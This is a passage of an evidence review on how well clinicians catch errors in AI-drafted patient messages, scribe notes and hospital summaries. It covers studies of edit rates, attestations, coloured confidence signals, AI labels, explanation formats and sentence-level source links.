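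### Better drafts and fewer edits

The protection also weakens as drafts improve and clinicians use more of them. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much editing a draft would need. The method splits a clinician's real reply into sentences and uses a language model to look for the same content in the AI draft. The clinician would have to add any sentence that has no match and delete any leftover material in the draft. The score combines these additions and deletions to estimate how much editing the draft would save.

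The Dartmouth team used 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, of which 144,000 were training data. The evaluation sets held 700 examples in total. No clinician used the drafts to answer a patient. The university's press article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, is misleading on this point because it describes a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies. It also reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, although the researchers had not yet measured editing time.

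The best models would have reduced editing by an estimated 25% to 26%. Using one clinician's reply as the draft for another would have reduced it by an estimated 24%, so a colleague's draft was no better than the AI's by this measure. Much of the editing that hospitals record may therefore reflect differences in judgement and style, which is another reason not to treat it as a count of errors.

More worryingly, models without special prompting or training asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and offered a medical assessment in 89%, compared with 34%. In the press article's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Every sentence in such a draft could be true, so a reviewer would have to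 think of the missing question on their own.

In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic rated replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients without knowing which system had written them. They judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of drafts from two systems the hospital had set up. Those two systems could search the hospital's full record and a separate radiotherapy database, which may account for much of the gap.

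If clinicians start using 70% of drafts instead of 20%, far more of the AI's text will depend on their review. They will also find fewer faults per draft, and Biro and colleagues expect vigilance to fall when that happens. But better drafts should also contain fewer errors, so the number reaching patients could rise or fall. The Mayo study doesn't show which, because it measured clinicians' opinions of the drafts, not whether they would have caught the errors. The raters' agreement on correctness was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for empathy.

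### Acknowledging once or for every message

The University of California, Irvine added a form of forced acknowledgment to its pilot of Epic's drafting tool, according to *When AI Writes Back* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The pilot began in July 2023 with a few early adopters and expanded one department at a time. By May 2024 any physician could join, but drafts appeared only after the physician had completed an acknowledgment process. The wording suggests that physicians did this once, when they enrolled. The paper's account of the pilot does not specify what they had to acknowledge, and the study did not test whether the step changed how they reviewed drafts.

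Hu and colleagues interviewed 21 physicians from the pilot between April and July 2024. All had been enrolled for at least three months, so few if any can have joined through the new process. Most said AI drafts were acceptable as long as a physician reviewed them and controlled what was sent. Several placed the responsibility on the user. One worried that overworked medical assistants would "just point and click".

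An acknowledgment at enrolment can explain the tool's weaknesses and make clear who is responsible for the reply. It takes a few minutes at most and never interrupts work. But the physicians interviewed at Irvine already accepted that responsibility. The acknowledgment also can't draw attention to a particular message, and clinicians may complete it months before they see the first dangerous draft.

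An acknowledgment for every message comes at the right moment, but clinicians can click it without thinking, as they could with the compulsory response in the painkiller trial. How quickly that becomes a habit probably depends on how often the acknowledgment appears. The two-button design makes it less frequent, because clinicians would see it only when they chose to start with a draft. Stanford's clinicians each started with about nine drafts in five weeks, so they would have seen it about twice a week. If the reply box had been pre-filled whenever a draft was available, the average clinician would have seen it about 12 times a week and the average gastroenterology nurse 38 times.

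At UC San Diego, replies that began as AI drafts included a default line telling the patient that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. The screen supplied this statement without asking the doctor to confirm it. California has a rule on disclosing AI in such messages, but this line also states that the doctor reviewed the message. One of the AI drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues print contains the line before any doctor has made a change. A doctor who clicked "Start with Draft" and sent the text without reading it would therefore have told the patient that they had reviewed and edited it.

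## AI-drafted visit notes and hospital summaries awaiting a signature

Clinicians must sign a visit note or hospital summary before it becomes final, so the signature is the most common forced acknowledgment in the record, and they give it many times a day. During a two-month pilot at UC Davis, the median physician used an ambient scribe for 169 notes and the heaviest user for 809 (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

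Because every note needs a signature, researchers have no group of unsigned notes to compare with the signed ones. They can instead look for errors in notes that clinicians have already signed. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that later notes, referrals and other AI tools reuse what a signed note contains, so one wrong dose can end up in the next medication list.

Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at UCSF, described an AI scribe's error at an April 2026 workshop (the slides begin with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*). She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

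### Dictated notes before and after signing

O'Kane and colleagues credit human review with reducing the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared the notes with the original audio at each stage.

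| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Transcriptionists therefore account for most of the improvement. The doctors' own review cut clinically significant errors from 41 to 21, or by about half. Physicians in the MedStar simulation did worse, correcting one-third of faulty drafts, but the doctors here were checking their own dictated words. An AI scribe composes the note itself, and no transcriptionist checks it before it reaches the clinician, so the 7.8% figure is a poor guide to how many errors remain in signed AI notes.

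When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Doctors had evidently signed some notes without reading them properly, even though the marks showed where to look. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many notes had blanks before signing, so the share that doctors overlooked is unknown. An unfilled blank is one of the few errors in text that a hard stop could prevent, since software can search for the marks and refuse the signature until they are gone.

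### The UC Davis scribe pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis, most in family or internal medicine, used an AI scribe to create 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts for four kinds of problem, scoring each from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

| Problem | Drafts with the problem | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
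| Invented statement | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one serious error, meaning a problem that scored 4 or 5. At that rate, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Others wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, or left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. A draft with a milder error listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

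The 94.7% figure describes drafts before editing, and it relies on ratings by the same physicians whose reviewing is in question. Any error a physician missed while rating a draft went uncounted, so the true share of drafts with serious errors is probably higher than 5.3%.

The scribe's vendor supplied separate data on editing for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. These figures are weak evidence of declining vigilance, though a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats them as a sign of it. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. If the 960 notes were of similar quality, physicians could have left far more than 14.9% unedited without missing an error, and they would have edited more than half of all the notes when there was no error to correct.

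Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice, yet gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. Only three of these specialists took part, but their heavy editing probably reflects how they like notes to read. Conversely, a vital correction can be tiny, such as changing "continue" to "stop", which alters about 0.3% of the words in a 300-word note.

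Taylor does not report whether physicians corrected the errors they found, so the pilot gives no catch rate. It does show that a small but important share of drafts needs correcting before signing.

### The NYU Langone hospital summaries

A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay for the next doctor. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested Epic's tool for drafting this text at NYU Langone Health in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They compared the clinician-written summaries in the records of 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 with new ones drafted by the AI.

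Ten resident physicians (doctors in training) edited both versions. They had ten minutes to read a patient's chart and three minutes to improve each summary, and the researchers did not tell them which one the AI had written. Eight attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) then compared the edited versions without knowing their origin. Two attendings judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

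The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text on average and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. The attendings found the edited AI summaries more complete, but their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly. They judged the clinician-written version freer of false or invented statements in 52 comparisons, though only slightly in 43 of those, and the AI version in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129.

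Attendings rated the texts after residents had edited them, and found more false statements in the ones residents had changed less. This makes it harder to treat light editing as a sign of a good draft, although the edit rates alone would suggest that the AI drafts had fewer problems.

In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), William Small warns that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. That may have happened here, but the residents didn't know which summaries the AI wrote, so they can't have deferred to it because it was a machine unless they recognised its style. Fluent writing may have made them less suspicious, whoever they thought the author was.

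The result could also have arisen if residents checked both kinds of draft equally carefully. Nobody rated the drafts before editing, so the AI versions may have started with more errors. Residents who caught half the errors in each kind of draft would then have left more in the AI versions. The AI drafts were also longer, averaging 282 words compared with 226, so residents had more to check in the same three minutes. Some of the heavier editing of the clinicians' summaries went into filling gaps, since residents added 82% more characters to them than to the AI drafts.

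The version of the tool in the study also worked from summaries of summaries, because the models of the time could not process a whole chart. Small and colleagues say that this often produced errors in the order of events, and that the workaround is no longer necessary with newer models. The study is reasonable evidence that false statements remain after a quick edit, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the reviewers and how much from the drafts.

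NYU Langone later added links from each fact in a summary to the original note. It also planned a randomised trial to compare note quality and time between clinicians with and without the tool. The trial would test the whole tool, so it could not isolate the effect of the links.

### What clinicians change and why

Two studies at UC Irvine looked more closely at the purpose of edits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. An edit could fall into more than one category. Tests, procedures or orders were the subject of 40.0% of edits, symptoms of 30.3%, medications of 27.3% and diagnoses of 25.9%. Where one draft listed "Keppra one pump" twice a day, the clinician changed the dose to 500 mg. Only 4.1% of edits changed how certain a statement sounded.

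The researchers had no recordings and did not check which version was right, so these percentages can't show that most editing corrects facts. A clinician who changes "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" may be correcting the AI or just being more specific. The sample also included only edited notes, so it can't show what clinicians missed in notes they signed unchanged.

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians. Of these, 26 mentioned making notes more professional or easier to review, 25 mentioned specialty detail and completeness, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 17 mentioned correcting the record. These counts don't show how often clinicians made each kind of edit. Some of the errors they described were serious. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another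 included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it.

The interviews also suggest how a signature might affect review. Clinicians know that the note may one day be used as evidence, and some edit with that in mind. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. Others complained that the AI turned their "possibly" into a definite diagnosis. Restoring the doubt in those cases corrects an error. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text, they added such qualifications more often than they removed them. Responsibility for the note evidently makes clinicians care about its wording, but they may still miss a wrong dose.

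Few clinicians at Irvine appear to sign every draft unedited. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 71,173 draft and final note sections. Of the 207 clinicians with enough sections to analyse, only 4 showed no change in any section. Counts of everyday and clinical terms both fell by more than a quarter, mostly because clinicians shortened the text. The method counted terms from a medical dictionary, so it could miss a corrected number.

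Clinicians at Irvine can also choose which sections of the draft to insert, whereas the Amsterdam scribe fills in the note automatically. Some clinicians use the AI only for the sections they trust. Yazdany does not use the AI's assessment and plan, because "writing IS part of my process for critical thinking in rheumatology". Leaving out a section gives the same protection as starting a blank reply to a patient's message.

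### Whether editing declines with months of use

If clinicians become complacent, they might edit AI notes less as they get used to a scribe. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) has the largest dataset on this question, covering 1,868 physicians in one academic health network from May 2024 to November 2025. When physicians kept an AI note, they left about 80% to 85% of its text unchanged, and that share was broadly stable in the months after they gained access to the scribe.

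In a statistical model in the same paper, however, the share of text accepted unedited was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months than in a physician's first month, and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve months. Aslim and colleagues interpret this as growing reliance on the scribe.

The model behind this estimate gives a rise of 30.5 points for primary care physicians alone, which is impossible if they accepted at least 80% of the text from the start. The sample seems to include months before physicians had access, with their acceptance entered as zero. If so, some of the apparent rise just reflects physicians starting to use the scribe. The stable curve is more believable, but it is an average and could hide physicians who edit less each month.

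Even a real decline in editing could have causes other than careless reading. The vendor may have improved the drafts, or physicians may have learned to work with the software. Several clinicians in the Irvine interviews had started describing their findings aloud so that the scribe would record them, for example by telling a patient "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm." Clinicians have less to add when the draft captures more of the examination.

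UCSF is also monitoring whether editing changes over time, but Yazdany's slides include no figures on this. According to the slides, the average progress note grew by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, so reviewers there have slightly more to read.

Taylor recommends that hospitals track the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes to spot changes in vigilance. A sudden rise in unedited notes would justify an investigation. But to find out whether clinicians' review had worsened, the hospital would have to compare signed notes from different months with what was said in the visits. It would need to do this promptly or keep a sample of recordings, because recordings may not be stored for long. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its audio and transcripts for only 30 days.

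### Reminders and attestation sentences

A pop-up reminder to check the note before signing adds little, because clinicians are already supposed to check a note before they sign it. It might help someone who was about to sign by accident or had forgotten that the note came from an AI. Otherwise, clinicians could dismiss it as easily as they could tick a confirmation box.

An attestation is a sentence in the note itself, such as "I reviewed this AI-drafted note and confirm that it is accurate." If the software adds it automatically, it is no better evidence that the clinician reviewed the note than the default line in UC San Diego's messages. Having to type it would take clinicians more effort, but they could still do so without reading the draft, or save the sentence as a shortcut. An attestation may be more useful to the next doctor, who learns that an AI drafted the note and may be quicker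 to question an odd statement.

In August 2025, Small and colleagues wrote that evidence was still needed on whether attestation workflows and disclaimers about AI errors improve documentation. The UC Davis, NYU Langone and UC Irvine studies tested neither. The closest evidence is from older software, in the painkiller alert in Philadelphia and the dictated notes that doctors signed with blanks still in them. Neither example gives much reason to expect a general reminder to help.

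Asking clinicians to check specific items seems more promising. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* recommends training them in a routine that goes beyond "review the draft" and focuses on medication names and doses, test details, patient identifiers and the certainty of diagnoses. The interview study also recommends a standard checklist.

The UC Davis survey was designed to measure draft quality, but its questions resemble such a checklist. One was whether the draft omitted anything the physician would have included, and physicians reported omissions more often than any other problem. They can evidently notice some missing information when a question directs them to look for it. The survey can't show how many omissions they would have found without the question, or how many they still missed. A trial could measure both by planting known errors in drafts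 and randomly assigning clinicians to sign as usual, see a general reminder or answer specific questions.

Physicians also needed a median of 38 seconds to answer the questions, or nearly 13 minutes over 20 visits, which would use up most of the daily time saving in Kuhn's figures. Even the UC Davis volunteers, who received repeated reminders, rated a median of 11 drafts when the team had asked for 20. A hospital could ask the questions for a random one in ten notes, which would take just over a minute a day, but the signature would still be the only check on the other nine.

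## A trial of coloured confidence signals in Lahore

Clinicians who can't check every AI draft closely could check a random sample, but they would use their time better if they knew which drafts were most likely to be wrong. A confidence signal is meant to show them this. The most direct test of one comes from a team led by the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, which has run two randomised trials of physicians using advice from ChatGPT. The first measured how much damage wrong advice did, and the second tested whether a coloured signal would reduce it.

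### Faulty advice and trained physicians

The first trial ran from June to August 2025. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, on each one. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

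Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some faulty advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The final diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because the second group also had three cases with correct advice. If those physicians did as well as the others on the correct cases, the errors lowered their scores on the faulty ones by about 28 points. Some of that difference is the help that correct advice would have given, since no group worked without ChatGPT. The physicians' twenty hours of training evidently did not protect them well enough. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of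 each group did so.

### How the traffic light works

In the second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the six written cases and three faulty recommendations but changed the screen for half of the physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the trial, which used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and included 72 physicians trained in AI use. A nudge is a design change that steers people's choices without restricting them.

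According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, physicians read each case on a purpose-built website and could expand a panel to see ChatGPT's recommendation, which the researchers had generated in advance. In the control group, the panel contained plain text. In the other group, it began with a line giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, followed by the recommendation with a numeric rating and a coloured light.

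Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, had each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean of the three ratings set the colour. Red meant a mean below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange meant a mean at or above that accuracy but under 100%, and green meant a mean of 100%. The table applies the rule to invented ratings, with an assumed benchmark accuracy of 80%.

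| Ratings from the three models | Mean | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 55% | 75% | Red |
| 95%, 90%, 85% | 90% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 97% | 99% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

A green light therefore required complete confidence from all three models, and the usual safety warning stayed on the screen even then. The light was a visual label that clinicians did not have to acknowledge, unlike the red alerts at Penda Health in Kenya.

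The rule compares benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, with a different quantity, the confidence rating a model produces when asked how sure it is. If the three models rate nearly everything at 95%, an 80% baseline will almost never produce a red light, while a 97% baseline will produce one nearly every time. A hospital that copied the rule would have to recheck it after every change of model.

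### Reading a gain of 7.6 points

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Faulty advice lowered scores by 14 points in the first trial, so a gain of this size would recover about half the loss, though the interval ranges from a tenth to nearly all of it. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and different physicians.

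The score combines points for several parts of a physician's answer, so it is not a catch rate. Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the registry record, lists how physicians earned points on each case. The most accurate final diagnosis was worth 18 points and a reasonable one 9. Each plausible alternative, each correct finding for or against a diagnosis, and each suitable next step was worth up to one point. If a case carried 40 points, a gain of about 7.6 percentage points could mean that each physician got one more final diagnosis right out of six. It could also mean that they listed three more correct findings in every case but changed no diagnoses, which would be of little use to patients.

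The abstract gives a single score across all six cases, so readers can't separate the cues' effect on faulty advice from their effect on correct advice. If the cues made no difference when the advice was correct, they raised scores on the faulty cases by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on the faulty cases and a loss of 5 on the others would produce nearly the same average. The second pattern would be worrying in a clinic because most advice there is correct, and cues that made doctors distrust it could do more harm than good.

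Physicians in the treatment group saw the benchmark line, the numeric rating and the light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The benchmark line might have worked as a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It might also have increased physicians' trust in ChatGPT, since one study in a review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that publishing a system's performance figures had that effect on clinicians. A group that saw lights of random colours would have shown whether the physicians were using the information in the colours or just slowing down because there was a light.

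The planted errors may also have made the signal look better than it would be in practice. A capable model would be unlikely to write the kind of mistake a researcher inserts into a good recommendation, and three other models have a fair chance of noticing it. ChatGPT's own mistakes are more likely to be ones that similar models share, and all three might rate those highly.

Finally, the physicians diagnosed patients on paper, under supervision, averaging 12.5 minutes per case, and half of the AI recommendations were faulty. A doctor reviewing a drafted message in the EHR may spend half a minute on it, and the draft is usually fine. The trial is good evidence that confidence cues can improve reasoning alongside AI advice, but it is still unknown how much they would increase the share of faulty EHR drafts that doctors catch.

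### A signal's errors in 1,000 drafts

Suppose the hypothetical clinic from the first section adds a confidence signal to its 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a serious error. The signal marks 80% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Drafts without one | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

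About 30% of the marked drafts are wrong, compared with just over 1% of the unmarked ones. The benefit depends on how clinicians respond to the marks. Assume that they normally catch a third of errors, as in the MedStar simulation, and that a mark makes them read closely enough to catch 80%.

| How clinicians respond | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 17 | 33 |
| Read marked drafts closely and the rest as usual | 35 | 15 |
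| Read marked drafts closely and skip the rest | 32 | 18 |

If the closer reading takes an extra 30 seconds per marked draft, it adds 68 minutes in total and catches about 18 more errors, which is less than four minutes per additional error. In the earlier example, slowing down on every draft took half an hour per additional error.

Clinicians who skip the unmarked drafts still catch more errors than they did without the signal, but only because they caught so few before. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of errors unaided would go from catching 40 to catching 32 if they began to skip. With these numbers, skipping reduces the number of errors caught whenever the unaided catch rate is above 64%, because the signal marks 80% of errors and reviewers catch 80% of those. If the signal marked only 40% of the wrong drafts, that threshold would fall to 32%, and even reviewers like the MedStar physicians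 would catch slightly fewer errors than they did unaided.

The same signal becomes less useful as the drafts improve. If 5 in 1,000 drafts had serious errors instead of 50, the signal would mark 4 of those 5 and about 100 correct drafts. Only one in 26 marked drafts would have a serious error, and clinicians would probably develop alert fatigue.

### False reassurance

The ten errors among the 865 unmarked drafts are the main danger. False reassurance is the belief that an output is safe because it carries a favourable sign or lacks a warning. Showing a green light on all 865 drafts would be right 855 times but would also put a green light on ten drafts with serious errors, whereas leaving them unmarked would at least avoid labelling them as safe. The Lahore rule is sensibly strict about green for this reason, but this strictness also makes green rare and leaves most drafts orange, which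 gives clinicians little help in deciding where to spend their time.

There is little evidence on this risk. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants, and found only two that tested the effect of showing how certain the system was. In one, showing certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the system indicated high certainty. In the other, experts benefited from an explanation when the AI's certainty was low, but non-experts did not.

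Warnings don't always work, either. In a small user study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), medical experts saw uncertainty scores beside a model's predictions and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the display gave no reason to doubt them. Citations can also give false reassurance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians who thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

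### Tags that say only "AI-generated"

An "AI-generated" tag would appear on all 1,000 of the clinic's drafts. Five per cent of them would still be wrong, so the tag can't help a clinician decide which ones to read closely. The clinician who asked for the draft also already knows that AI wrote it. Like an attestation, the tag is more useful to the next doctor who opens the note.

Clinicians may also get tired of seeing AI mentioned. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. Interviewees compared pairs of mock alerts that recommended a different intravenous fluid, and 8 of the 11 preferred the version that did not mention AI. One intensive care physician, who also does AI research, said that people were "getting burnt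 out by the term". A nurse thought that seeing "recommended by AI" on everything could make people distrustful.

These are preferences about mock-ups, and the study did not measure whether anyone reviewed the advice better or worse. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways at once, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order, so the 8 out of 11 result can't be attributed to the word "AI" alone. Clinicians' dislike of a tag gives reason to expect that they will soon stop reading one that appears on every item, but it is not a good reason to hide where text came from, especially as all 57 survey respondents rated transparency as important.

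*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) did measure performance. It appears to report the experiment described in the first section, which attributed the same advice to either an AI or a human expert. Each of the 265 physicians read eight chest X-rays, two of which came with wrong advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but they relied on it just as much. Across both labels, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got both misleading cases wrong. If a hospital asked its doctors whether an AI label made them more sceptical, some might therefore say yes even though the label had not changed their decisions.

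*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials but only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. These inconsistent effects make labels a weak basis for a safety measure.

### Boxes on X-rays and results kept on file

Other display choices have had measurable effects in radiology. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from AI programs but the researchers had written. The result was "normal"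 for four patients with cancer and "abnormal" for eight without it.

In one session the researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would not be saved, and in the other two that they would be. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal". The table covers only the 12 images with wrong results and five radiologists. The researchers excluded one other radiologist from the analysis, who had seen through the cover story.

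| Session | Cancers missed | Unneeded follow-up scans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not kept, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Comparing the first row with the others gives the clearest measure of false reassurance here. Radiologists who almost never missed these cancers on their own missed between a fifth and a third of them when the screen showed "normal". The display changed the size of this effect but did not come close to removing it.

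The box seems to have reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% on images that had no box because the AI result was "normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for these. This is plausible, and would support using signals that mark only some drafts. But five radiologists read four images each, so the difference amounts to two or three of 20 readings. The session with boxes also always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every image three times.

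Telling radiologists that the AI result would stay on file increased unneeded scans from 80.5% to 86.0%, a difference of about two readings in 40. The rise in missed cancers was not statistically significant. Unneeded scans probably rose because people are more reluctant to contradict an AI when the disagreement is on record. This complicates the mammography study's suggestion that users should feel accountable for their decisions. An EHR that logs every dismissed flag may make clinicians more careful, or it may make them agree with the AI because that seems safer. These radiologists knew that no lawyer would see their answers, so the pressure to agree could be stronger in a real hospital.

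### The format of an explanation

A screen can also show why the AI reached its conclusion, and the layout of that explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with advice from GPT-4. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

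| Format | GPT-4's own diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 13 of 20 | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list of five, the diagnosis in question is the top one. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

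Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. Much of their advantage over that group may have come from getting better advice and being more willing to accept it when it was right. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant when the analysis covered only cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. However, a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured it.

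The result for the ranked list is more useful to designers. Radiologists who saw the list accepted wrong advice at least twice as often as the others, even though doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses and a list seems to guard against settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list look complete, so readers stop thinking about what is missing. If so, an AI-drafted assessment with five numbered problems could discourage a clinician from looking for others.

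Longer explanations also take more time to read. The step-by-step version averaged 189 words, three times the length of the plain diagnosis and longer than many of the patient messages and replies that clinicians would check.

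## Links from each AI sentence to its source

Confidence signals help clinicians choose which drafts to check, but they still have to find the evidence themselves. If a patient has hundreds of notes, they may have to open several to confirm one sentence. A source link is meant to reduce this work by taking them straight to the passage the sentence is based on.

Links matter most when the reviewer has never met the patient. A doctor checking a scribe's note can compare it with their memory of the visit, but a doctor reading a summary of ten years of records can compare it only with the records.

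A document-level citation names the note a statement came from, such as "cardiology note, 3 March", but the reader has to find the passage. A sentence-level link opens the note at the passage and highlights it. The table uses invented times for a summary of 20 statements.

| Design | How the clinician checks a statement | Time for one | Time for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | Searches the chart | 40 seconds | 13 min 20 s |
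| Document-level citation | Opens the note and looks for the passage | 20 seconds | 6 min 40 s |
| Sentence-level link | Clicks and reads the highlighted text | 5 seconds | 1 min 40 s |

Few clinicians would spend 13 minutes checking a summary, but some might spend less than two.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries with document-level citations. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's history of heart failure, using either the record alone or the record plus a summary with its references listed at the bottom. They took 9.45 minutes on average with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was also similar, at 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it. The physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling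 down to see where each statement came from. They suggested showing the source when the reader hovers over a reference.

### How "click to inspect" finds the source

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) presents a design in which every sentence of an AI-generated summary is clickable and no citations are visible. Clicking a sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

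To match a summary sentence to its source, the software splits the note into sentences. A language model turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that sentences about similar things get similar lists. The software also creates an embedding for the summary sentence and compares it with the embedding of every sentence in the note.

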